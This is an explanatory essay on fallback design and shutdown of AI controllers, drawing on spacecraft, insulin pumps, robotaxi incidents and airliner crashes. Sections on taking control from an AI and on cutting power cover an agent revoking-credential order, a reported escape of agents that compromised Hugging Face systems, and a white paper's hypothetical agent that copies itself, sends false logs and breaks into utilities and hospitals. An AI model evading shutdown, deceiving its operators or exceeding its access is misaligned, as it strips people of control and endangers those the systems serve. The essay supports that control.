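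The crew restored it in August. With another Shuttle docked to hold the station steady, the cosmonauts replaced the old boxes and most of the cables. One new cable was about 40 cm too short, so they checked the original for corrosion and kept it. They made a thermal barrier from a spare reference book and grey tape. Finally, they removed the jumper cables and checked that the computers still worked. They had a tested substitute in control throughout the repair, which they had not had time to arrange in June.

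Oberg argues that the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. That may be too strong, since the crew made the decisive repair with cables they already had in orbit. But restoring the computers took about three days, and the station was large and had other equipment to rely on. By the estimate above, carbon dioxide in a 100 m³ cabin with four people and no other way to remove it would have reached 4% after 40 hours. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) also warns that the risk to crews is growing as missions go to places that are hard to support from Earth.

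### What NASA requires now

Human rating is NASA's process for certifying that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets the rules for future deep-space systems other than the Orion capsule, its rocket and their ground equipment. It requires that the crew be able to manually override high-level automation, including automatic mode changes and automatic decisions to abort a mission, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. NASA's general technical standard for human rating has the same rule (NASA, 2023).

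Manual control doesn't require the crew to operate each valve separately. Bayt gives the example of rocket engines, where people can't meter the propellant through individual valves but can use a throttle that moves several of them together. For a spacecraft's flight path, however, the crew must be able to choose any course that the flight controls allow, not just one from a menu provided by the automatic guidance. If the guidance were an AI, the crew would need a way to steer without first sending a request to the AI.

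Neither document demands a dissimilar backup in every case. The system must tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, and the designers decide through safety analysis whether the spare should be similar or different. Bayt's guidance leans towards a different one where software is concerned. It describes identical software failing on several machines at once as the "most insidious failure mode", and gives designers three ways to deal with it:

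- Provide a full alternative, which may use dissimilar software. This is the preferred choice.
- Recover or repair the software, if analysis shows that there is time before the failure becomes catastrophic.
- Accept the risk, with a written justification, if neither of the others is practical.

The time estimate from the start of this section applies to the second option. Restarting is a reasonable plan for a computer that controls the air in a large cabin, but not for one that controls the last minute of a landing. A designer who relies on a restart must also show that it will clear the fault. In 2007, restarting the station's computers did not work until the crew had bypassed the faulty device.

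The rules also require functions that keep the crew alive to work without communication with Earth, so an AI model in a data centre on the ground could not be the only controller of a habitat's air supply. Emergency equipment, such as breathing masks and fire extinguishers, doesn't count towards the required tolerance of failures, because it limits the harm after something has gone wrong but can't be relied on to prevent it.

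The Orion capsule has the preferred kind of backup. Its main computers run identical software on identical hardware, and NASA's *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)* states that a single problem could stop them all. The backup uses different hardware, a different operating system and a different compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), and it shares no software libraries with the main system. Separate source code alone would give less protection, because two programs can inherit the same bug from a shared library.

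For a habitat, the same approach would mean letting an AI plan power use and schedule maintenance while simple controllers run the fans and remove carbon dioxide. If the AI became unreliable, the crew could disconnect it and lose only the planning and scheduling. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an astronaut disconnects the higher functions of HAL 9000, the ship's murderous computer, while life support continues.

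### Fallback modes in medical devices

Medicine has a more routine version of this arrangement. A *physiologic closed-loop* device measures something in the patient's body and adjusts treatment automatically. Examples include ventilators that change the oxygen supply and pumps that control blood pressure with drugs. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for such controllers. The guidance uses the standard's definition of *fallback mode*, the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating as intended.

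The FDA gives the example of a drug-delivery device that loses its sensor. The device can keep giving the drug at a fixed, predetermined rate while it alerts the user. It should also display why it changed mode, how much drug it has given and how the patient's vital signs have changed. A nurse who sees only an alarm would have to work all this out before deciding on a dose.

The fallback mode must also let the user take over. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider how quickly the user can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. It recommends testing whether users can perform the tasks the fallback mode requires. The fallback should also stay safe for at least as long as a trained person typically takes to arrive.

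Some limits should apply before any fault occurs. For example, an anaesthesia machine's controller should not be able to deliver a gas mixture with less than 21% oxygen. Good automatic control can hide a patient's decline. If a device keeps blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, the blood pressure alarm does not sound while the patient gets worse. The FDA therefore recommends displaying the current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary.

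The guidance is not legally binding and has no specific recommendations on machine learning. Under it, manufacturers who use a learned controller should describe the model and its training, and discuss their test plans with the agency. The fixed-rate fallback needs no change, though, because it doesn't depend on how the automatic controller works.

### What an insulin pump does without its sensor

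The MiniMed 780G, an insulin pump worn by people with type 1 diabetes, has a two-stage fallback. In automatic mode, the pump adjusts the background insulin dose every five minutes, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. Its manufacturer, Medtronic, says this mode uses a PID controller that corrects for insulin already given, which is a conventional control method.

When the readings become unusable, the pump can continue for up to four hours with a background dose calculated from past deliveries. If it still has no usable readings after that, it leaves automatic mode. MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* lists the other triggers: the user turns the mode off, turns off or disconnects the sensor, or suspends all insulin for four hours. MiniMed's *School nurse guide* explains that in manual mode, the pump delivers background insulin at preprogrammed rates and users arrange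 their own doses for meals.

Stopping would not be a safe state for long, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. But the programmed rate is safe only for a while too. Suppose it is 1 unit an hour, and the automatic mode had cut the dose to 0.4 units an hour because the user had been exercising. A switch to the programmed rate then gives 0.6 units an hour too much. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, two hours of the excess will eventually lower it by

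0.6 × 2 × 50 = 60 mg/dL.

That would take a normal level of 110 mg/dL down to 50, which is dangerously low. If illness had instead raised the automatic dose to 1.6 units an hour, two hours at the programmed rate would leave the level about 60 mg/dL too high, which is much less urgent. This calculation is rough because food and activity also affect glucose, but it suggests a fallback dose should err on the low side when nobody can check the patient soon.

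In manual mode, the pump can also suspend insulin when glucose is low or predicted to become low, which Medtronic describes as a backup for the automatic mode. But this feature is optional, is off by default and relies on the same glucose sensor. If the pump left automatic mode because the sensor failed, the feature is unavailable too, and the user has to check their glucose with a separate blood test.

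The pump may also require a blood test before it returns to automatic mode. The older 770G model was stricter in some ways. It left automatic mode after 90 minutes on its temporary fixed dose, according to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*. If an alarm reset the pump, the user had to turn automatic mode back on and wait through a five-hour warm-up.

A controller that restarts without a record of recent doses can be dangerous even if its software works correctly. Insulin stays active for hours, so if a user has just given themselves 3 units by hand and the controller has no record of it, it may respond to a high reading by giving about the same dose again. The FDA recommends that before a device resumes automatic control, it ask the user what treatment they gave during the interruption.

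## How is control taken away from a running AI?

The natural response to a faulty AI is to switch it off, but in most plants that should be the last step. The valve needs a working controller the whole time, so the backup has to be in charge before the AI stops. An orderly shutdown runs in this order:

1. Confirm that the backup is healthy.
2. Choose the smallest measure that will deal with the fault.
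3. Transfer control to the backup.
4. Cut the AI's path to the actuators and revoke its credentials.
5. Check with independent sensors that the plant is responding to the backup.
6. Save the logs.
7. Stop the AI process.

When a monitor switches to the backup automatically, nobody has time to check the backup's health or choose a measure first. The monitor therefore has to check the backup's health continuously, and the engineers have to decide in advance which measure each kind of alarm triggers.

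### Why the AI stops last

Suppose the tank's valve is 62% open, the water is at 8 m and nobody is drawing any. An operator stops the AI process before doing anything else. Some valves have a spring that closes them when the control signal disappears, but a motor-driven valve usually stays where it was. If the valve stays 62% open, the water rises 0.124 m a minute and reaches the 10 m limit in 16 minutes.

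If the operator then finds that the backup has a flat battery, they have only those 16 minutes to fix it or send someone to the valve. If they had checked the backup first, they would have found the flat battery while the AI was still moving the valve, perhaps badly, but with some chance of closing it in time.

An emergency can reverse the order. If a worker's hand is under the ram of a metal press, the operator should cut the power immediately, because the press is safe without any controller. If the tank level has reached 9.8 m and is still rising, the operator should trip the spring-loaded second valve and deal with the AI afterwards. In both cases, for the next few minutes, the plant is safer with no controller than with the AI.

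An AI agent that can change settings is another exception. Operators should revoke the agent's access to settings before checking the backup's health, because the check is unreliable if the agent can still edit the backup. They can leave the agent's process running until the backup controls the valve.

### Checking the backup

A health check for the tank's backup can be short. Its level reading should be consistent with the flow meter readings, its settings should match the approved version, and its battery should be charged. These checks don't show whether the backup can move the valve, but engineers can test that on a quiet day by letting it shift the valve a few percent and watching the flow.

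The operators should also ask whether the AI's fault could disable the backup. In 2023, a flight plan stopped the main British flight-planning system, and the backup, which had been in working order, failed when it received the same plan.

If the backup is out of order, removing the AI would leave the valve with no controller, so it may be safer to keep the AI in control within tighter limits until someone can operate the valve by hand. If the plant can safely stop, the operators can use the protection system to stop it.

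### The smallest sufficient measure

| Measure | On the tank | When it may be enough | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the limits | A local controller caps the valve at 40% | The AI's performance has slipped, but its sensors agree | An agent can edit the limits |
| Advice only | The AI displays a valve position and an operator sets it | Commands look doubtful, and people have time to review them | The advice is wrong in a way operators can't see |
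| Remove control | The backup drives the valve while the AI runs without outputs | Commands are wrong or late | The AI can reach the valve by another route |
| Stop the computer | The AI process ends | An intruder may be using the AI, or an agent has exceeded its authority | Nothing else is controlling the valve, or copies run elsewhere |

Narrower limits mainly allow more time to respond. With the valve capped at 40% and nobody drawing water, the level takes 25 minutes to rise from 8 m to 10 m, compared with 10 minutes when the valve is fully open. But a limit that makes one accident less likely can cause another. The cap also restricts the inflow to 0.8 m³ a minute, so if consumers draw the maximum of 1.5 m³ a minute, the tank empties in just under two hours.

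It makes sense to start with the mildest measure, because operators lose more with each stronger one and each brings its own risks. If the ENEOS AI is only a little off, its operators might reasonably try a tighter limit first, since switching it off means going back to adjusting valves by hand. The tank's operators lose only cheap electricity when the backup takes over, so they have little reason to spend time on the first two measures.

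### Transferring control without a jump

A valve should not move suddenly just because a different controller has taken over. When one on a long pipe closes quickly, it stops a moving column of water, and the pressure surge can damage the pipe.

Suppose the tank's backup is a conventional loop that holds the level at 7 m. It computes the valve opening as

u = K · e + I,

where *K* is a fixed gain, *e* is the level error and *I* is the correction that has accumulated from past errors. These are the first two terms of the PID formula. If *K* is 20% per metre and the water stands at 6.5 m, then *e* is 0.5 m and K · e gives 10%.

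The AI has left the valve at 62%. If *I* starts at zero, the backup's first command is 10%, and the inflow drops from 1.24 to 0.2 m³ a minute for no good reason. To avoid the jump, the backup sets

I = 62% − 10% = 52%.

The backup's first command is then 62%, so the valve doesn't move. The backup then corrects the level at its own rate. It should take the 62% from the valve's measured position, not from the AI's last command, because the valve may still have been moving when the backup took over.

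The backup also has to avoid building up a correction while it waits. Suppose it adds 1 percentage point to *I* per minute for each metre the level is below its target. The AI keeps the tank at 6.5 m, half a metre below that target, for three hours until electricity gets cheaper. The waiting backup adds 0.5 × 180 = 90 points to *I*, so it opens the valve fully when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by having the backup recalculate *I* from the actual valve position at every step until it takes control.

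### When the valve position is the fault

Matching the AI's last valve position is dangerous if that position is wrong. Suppose the valve is at 62%, the water is at 9 m and nobody is drawing any. K · e is now −40%, so the backup sets *I* to 102% to avoid a jump. It then starts to close the valve, but only as fast as its two terms change. With the constants above, the valve takes about 16 minutes to shut, and the water reaches 9.94 m, nearly flooding the room.

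In this case the backup should ignore the 62% and close the valve at a limited rate, since shut is the known safe position here. Closing from 62% at the valve's normal speed takes 74 seconds, during which the level rises 0.08 m.

Closing the valve more slowly protects the pipe but reduces the safety margin. If the pipe can tolerate only 10 percentage points a minute, a fully open valve takes ten minutes to close and lets in another metre of water. The highest safe switching level for this tank then drops from 9.5 m to 8.7 m, so a monitor set to 9 m would trigger too late.

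The backup can choose between the two methods based on the reason for the handover. After a timeout, the last valve position was probably reasonable, so matching it makes sense. After a hard limit or a disagreement between sensors, the backup should go to the safe value.

### After the transfer

The AI may keep sending commands after the backup takes over. If both can control the same valve, they will move it back and forth, and a delayed command from the AI can reopen it minutes after the backup has closed it. A hardware switch like the Space Shuttle's should therefore disconnect the AI's output.

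Revoking credentials takes longer, because an AI agent may have several accounts and access tokens. Changing a password may not end sessions that are already open, so someone has to close those too. The CISA guidance advises operators to keep an inventory of AI components and the other components that rely on them. Operators can use this inventory during a shutdown to see what else will stop. For example, if the pump schedule uses the AI's demand forecast, it will need a forecast from another source.

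Next, the operators check that the plant is doing what the backup commands. If the backup has set the valve to 30%, the inflow meter should read 0.6 m³ a minute. Checking the inflow is faster than watching the level. The level sensor may be wrong by 0.1 m, so two readings can differ by 0.2 m from error alone. If the level is falling 0.05 m a minute, it takes about four minutes to be sure that it is falling. The operators should not rely on a display that the AI supplies when they check the inflow.

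The operators save the logs before they stop the AI because some evidence, such as queued commands and the model's latest inputs, exists only in the computer's working memory. Rules on evidence may also require it. They should copy the logs and the plant's own record of levels and valve positions to storage the AI can't write to, since a compromised AI's logs may be false. Saving can take an hour without harm if the AI is fully isolated. If an intruder might still be using it, it is better to accept a shorter record and stop the AI sooner.

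Stopping the process can also take more than one command. Many servers automatically restart a program when it stops, so the operators have to disable automatic restarts first. A large AI may also have no single process to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers.

### Google's cooling system

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), published by Google, is an early description of a design with several of these features. The AI directly controlled the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it received readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the AI chose the action that would use the least energy within its safety constraints.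 The AI ran in the cloud, and a local control system at each data centre checked its instructions against a second set of constraints before carrying them out.

There were two ways to take control away from the AI. If it violated a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, and the conventional rules on site took over. Google designed the transfer to be smooth to prevent sudden changes in the cooling equipment. These resemble the tank's two cases, where a violated limit requires a known safe value and a planned exit can start from current conditions.

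Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system left AI mode or how large the changes were when it did. A cooling failure mainly threatens servers, so the design is better evidence that engineers can build such a handover than that the handover would protect people.

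Later work has applied similar ideas where the stakes are higher, as at ENEOS and Aramco's Fadhili plant. CISA's December 2025 guidance tells operators to include instructions for bypassing or replacing an AI in their existing safety and incident procedures. Staff would then find the steps in the manual they already use.

Software companies are now automating the decision to stop an AI. Axios reports that OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", after its agents escaped their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform. Stopping an office agent usually doesn't leave equipment in a dangerous state, but stopping an AI that runs a plant could, for example by leaving a valve open. A plant's automatic shutdown procedure would therefore have to transfer control of the equipment before stopping the AI.

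### A car that should have stayed where it was

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. As Fortune (2024) describes, the taxi stopped after detecting her but then began to pull over with her pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet (6 m), and she survived with severe injuries.

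Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some crashes, which it told regulators was meant to reduce danger and disruption (Fortune, 2023). According to its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software made the car either pull over or stay still, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software could therefore have kept the car still in this crash, which was the right response, but it made the car pull over instead.

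Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the software had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the crash. It then classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. Exponent's analysis found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

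Cruise paid for Exponent's report, and when California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise's account therefore calls for caution in general. There is less reason to doubt the report's finding on the technical cause, which is damaging to Cruise and agrees with the company's filing for the recall of 950 vehicles. In its recall notice, NHTSA warns that moving a car after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

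### Cars that should have kept moving

Stopping can be the wrong response. In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The traffic lights went out, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stood motionless at junctions. Waymo had more than 800 driverless cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

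The software in Waymo's cars treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour to a staff of ten, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request. About 13 requests arrive each minute, and the staff can answer 20. If a blackout makes every car send a request every ten minutes, 80 arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. So waiting for a person, which is a safe fallback for one car, fails when a single cause affects the whole fleet.

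Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This was a better shutdown because the cars parked in suitable places and did not all move at once. Some robotaxis were blocking others, which can make stopped cars difficult to clear. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, a company may have to move particular cars first, which is hard if its system treats each car as independent. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

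A more dangerous case followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu halted in traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. A screen in one car displayed a message that staff should arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

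Police reported no injuries and blamed a system fault without explaining it. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" routine that stopped each car where it was. Several other vehicles ran into the stopped cars. The commentary's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since Baidu had not commented on the cause by late April.

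China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles after the failure, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations had resumed by July. The Chinese commentary says a draft national standard would require a car's onboard system to handle a lost connection. This requirement seems right, because a car on a ring road still has its cameras, brakes and steering when it loses its connection to the cloud.

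Two later cases in San Francisco show how a stopped car's situation can get worse. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some stayed there until their batteries ran out. Tow trucks removed some of them. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several more stalled in flooded streets in November. The water was up to three feet deep in places, and a car that is safe when it stops may not stay safe if the water around it is rising.

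### The safe action depends on the present state

In San Francisco in 2023 the car should have stayed still, and in Wuhan the cars on the ring road probably should have driven on to somewhere safer. No single emergency action would have been right for both. What matters is how long the plant can remain safe after an action, given its state at that moment. An action is acceptable if

time until harm > time until help arrives.

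Suppose everyone loses control of the tank's valve, and the only choice is whether to leave it shut or fully open. The worst case for a shut valve is full demand, and the worst case for an open valve is no demand:

| Water level | Valve shut at full demand: tank empty after | Valve open with no demand: overflow after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 5 m | 33 minutes | 25 minutes |
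| 9 m | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |

If an operator needs 20 minutes to reach the valve, it has to be left shut when the tank level is 9 m and open when it is 2 m. Either position is acceptable at 5 m. Always shutting the valve would cut off the hospital when the tank is low, and always holding its last position would sometimes flood the room. The time until someone can take over matters as much as how long the system can safely be left in its fallback state. A car stopped on a ring road for two hours is at much greater risk than one stopped for five minutes.

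A car can also choose its action according to its state but be wrong about that state, as happened in the Cruise crash. For cases where the state is uncertain, engineers should compare the harm each action would do if the software is wrong. Suppose a car has just hit something and the software isn't sure what. Staying still on a city street may block traffic or get the car hit from behind, but moving may drag someone. Staying still for a minute also gives a remote operator time to look at the cameras, while an injury from moving can't be undone.

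By this comparison, staying still would have been the better choice in San Francisco, but moving to the edge is better on a fast ring road when there is no sign of a collision.

### Cutting the electricity

If the AI doesn't respond to anything else, the operators can cut its power. For a computer next to the tank, they do this by opening a circuit breaker. That breaker should supply only the AI, because if it also feeds the backup or the valve's motor, opening it leaves the valve stuck at 62%. The AI's computer may also have its own battery, which keeps it running after the breaker is opened. Fifteen minutes on battery is too long if the tank is at 8 m with the valve fully open, because the water overflows in 10 minutes.

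If the AI runs in a distant data centre, the operators can't reach its power supply, but they can disconnect the plant's network link to it. The AI may keep running, but it can no longer send commands through that link.

Governments would face a harder problem if an AI agent escaped the control of the company running it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off the electricity to stop such an agent.

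The authorities would first have to find the AI. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the AI could be in any of a large number of smaller, less visible sites. Cutting the grid connection might then do little to stop it, because data centres have their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

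The legal route is also slow. If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, the most realistic option is a court order. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) reports that getting one could take long enough for an agent to copy itself to another site. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power probably won't work if an agent can move faster than anyone can find it and issue an order.

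Disconnecting a data centre from the grid can be treated as the last of six measures. The earlier ones are monitoring, revoking credentials and network access, shutting down the model, having the data centre's operator shut the facility, and compelling network companies to disconnect the facility. Each can fail for a different reason. For example, an agent may hold credentials that nobody knows about, or copies may be running on computers that the developer doesn't control. A capable agent might also cause several of these failures by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown.

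Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how this could happen. A medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending the company false logs. Because the case is invented, it can't show how likely such an escape is, and the analysis covers only American law. But the argument about backup power is based on real events, and it applies whatever the reason for the disconnection.

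Most of the legal difficulty does not apply to a faulty plant controller. Colgan and colleagues exclude ordinary system failures because the authorities can order the system's owner to act, and a water company doesn't need a court's permission to switch off its own AI. But if the tank's AI runs in a shared data centre and the authorities cut the power there to stop another customer's agent, the tank will stop receiving commands without warning. The backup should then take over as it would after any crash, as long as it doesn't depend on the same data centre.

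## Can people run the system by hand while the AI is off?

If a backup simply shuts the tank's valve, a hospital has an hour of water at full draw, but repairing the AI may take weeks, so someone may have to work the valve by hand. To succeed, the operators need enough time to take over before the plant reaches a limit, enough information to choose the right action, a physical means of carrying it out, and recent practice. They need all four, because even a skilled operator can't prevent a flood if the valve is jammed.

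### Enough time

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in driving simulators. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control from an automated car on a simulated motorway. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel 800 m. The drivers would probably have responded faster to an alarm, since nothing urgent was happening, but a designer has to allow for the slowest person.

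In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking the wheel.

An operator in a plant may have to walk to the equipment as well. Suppose someone needs five minutes to respond to the alarm and reach the tank's valve, and ten minutes to close it with a handwheel. With the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises 1 m before the operator starts and another 1 m while the valve closes. The latest safe reading for the alarm is therefore

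10 − 1.0 (getting there) − 1.0 (closing) − 0.2 (between checks) − 0.1 (sensor error) = 7.7 m.

The automatic backup does not need to act until the tank level reaches 9.5 m. If a person acts as the backup instead, the AI can use 1.8 m less of the tank, even if that person knows at once what to do.

### Enough information: Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which was conventional automation without AI, disconnected. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone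 on board.

A light and an alarm alerted the two co-pilots in the cockpit that the autopilot had disconnected. A screen then listed other losses, including automatic thrust and some flight control protections. No message gave the cause, although the computers had detected inconsistent airspeed readings. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. BEA thought this could lead a crew to fear flying too fast, when the real danger was a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

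The pilots noticed within about ten seconds that the speed readings were wrong, but neither called for the procedure for that fault. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Another alarm had already been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected.

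Two details matter for control room design. First, the bars on the pilots' displays that show where to point the nose disappeared and came back several times, and at one stage they indicated a climb. BEA suggests that their return made them more credible. An AI's recommendations should also disappear when it loses control, but they should stay off until a person turns them back on. Second, the speed fault was short. The right-hand display was wrong for 61 seconds at most, partly because a co-pilot, trying to help, switched it to another source just as the original one was about to recover.

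BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed readings. More broadly, it criticized the assumption that a crew will first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. Here the crew's failure to steady the aircraft made diagnosis impossible. The same confusion disabled both steps, which makes this a common-cause failure within the human backup.

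The investigators also studied earlier losses of airspeed in cruise and found that those crews had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant.

A useful display for the tank would show the independent level reading, the measured valve position, both flows and the time left at the current rate. It would also give the reason for the handover, such as "level sensor A disagrees with the flow meters". None of this information should come from the AI or its network. The display should also be short, because Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a stream of AI alerts can overwhelm operators and that people handle complexity less well under stress.

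### A means of acting: Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, a conventional flight-control program, to push the nose down repeatedly by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The crew used the cutout switches to disconnect MCAS, but the switches also disconnected the electric motor that the pilots used to adjust the stabiliser. The only way left to adjust it was to turn a wheel by hand.

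The first officer tried turning the wheel by hand and reported that it was not working. FlightGlobal's report on the Ethiopian investigators' interim findings explains that the aircraft was flying at 340 knots and that correcting the stabiliser would have taken about 40 turns of the wheel. In simulator tests with the stabiliser equally far out of position, pilots could not move the wheel at all above 220 knots.

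For two and a half minutes the crew held the nose up by pulling on the control columns with an average force of 94 lb (about 43 kg). Then someone restored the electric motor, which also reconnected MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed 33 seconds later. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* gives the immovable wheel as the reason for switching the motor back on. That is the most likely explanation, though FlightGlobal notes that the investigators had not given one.

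The French investigators, who took part in the inquiry, put more weight on the crew's actions. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* says they faulted the captain for not reducing thrust when the speed became excessive, and the crew for making too little use of the electric motor while they had it. Both points can be true, because the wheel would have been usable at a lower speed and the crew were busy with an aircraft that kept diving.

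Boeing had counted on the pilots as the backup. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* lists the final report's finding that the company assumed they would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it with the column, the electric motor and an existing checklist. But the hand wheel, like any backup controller, had a limited recoverable set. It worked when the aircraft was slow and the stabiliser nearly in position, and the crew needed it outside those conditions. Changes to MCAS before the MAX returned to service dealt with the software, but any manual control may be needed in conditions where it doesn't work.

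The tank's engineers should therefore test the handwheel at the highest flow and pressure, when it is hardest to turn, and not during a maintenance shutdown. They should also wire the AI's cutoff so that the operator can still run the valve's motor with a separate push-button. On the 737 MAX, the pilots could not turn off the faulty program without also losing the electric motor that moved the stabilizer.

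### Practised skill

The Air France co-pilots had trained for unreliable airspeed in a simulator exercise set shortly after take-off. Neither had practised the procedure, or any manual flying, at cruising altitude. Some of the airline's pilots said the exercise produced no warning messages, whereas the real event produced many. The exercises also lacked surprise, because the trainees more or less knew which failure was coming.

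Lack of practice affects some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. An operator at the tank would probably remember how to turn the valve, but might be slow to judge how far.

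Evidence about AI in particular has begun to come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

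That is a large drop within a few months, but the study compared different patients at different times, so another change, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of it. Spotting growths on a screen is also a different skill from running a plant. The finding is still relevant to plants because it suggests that experienced people may get worse at a task they regularly perform if an AI usually helps them with it.

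The risk is greater where people stop doing the task altogether. Someone who joined the ENEOS plant in 2023 may never have set the distillation tower's valves by hand for a full shift.

### A rate that people can keep up

Operators who take over from an AI usually can't match its output, so they should run the system at a lower rate. In the 2023 British air traffic failure, restrictions on departures kept traffic within what staff could process by hand. Engineers can work out this rate in advance.

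Suppose one operator controls the tank by hand, starting with the water at 5 m. Demand varies between 0 and 1.5 m³ a minute, so the operator sets the inflow to the midpoint, 0.75 m³ a minute. The level can then rise or fall by at most 0.075 m a minute. If the operator comes back every half hour, the level will move by no more than 2.25 m between visits, which is safe. After 67 minutes without a visit, the tank could be empty or overflowing.

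If the water company asks customers to limit their use to 1 m³ a minute, the operator can set the inflow to 0.5 m³ a minute, and the longest possible gap grows to 100 minutes. Customers get less water, but the operator has time to eat, deal with another alarm or help with the repair.

Running the system by hand also takes enough staff to cover every shift, including nights. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and sickness are included. A plant that has cut its control-room staff to one person per shift because the AI does most of the work can probably get through an afternoon without the AI by calling people in, but not a three-week repair. It also can't train new operators in the first week of the outage.

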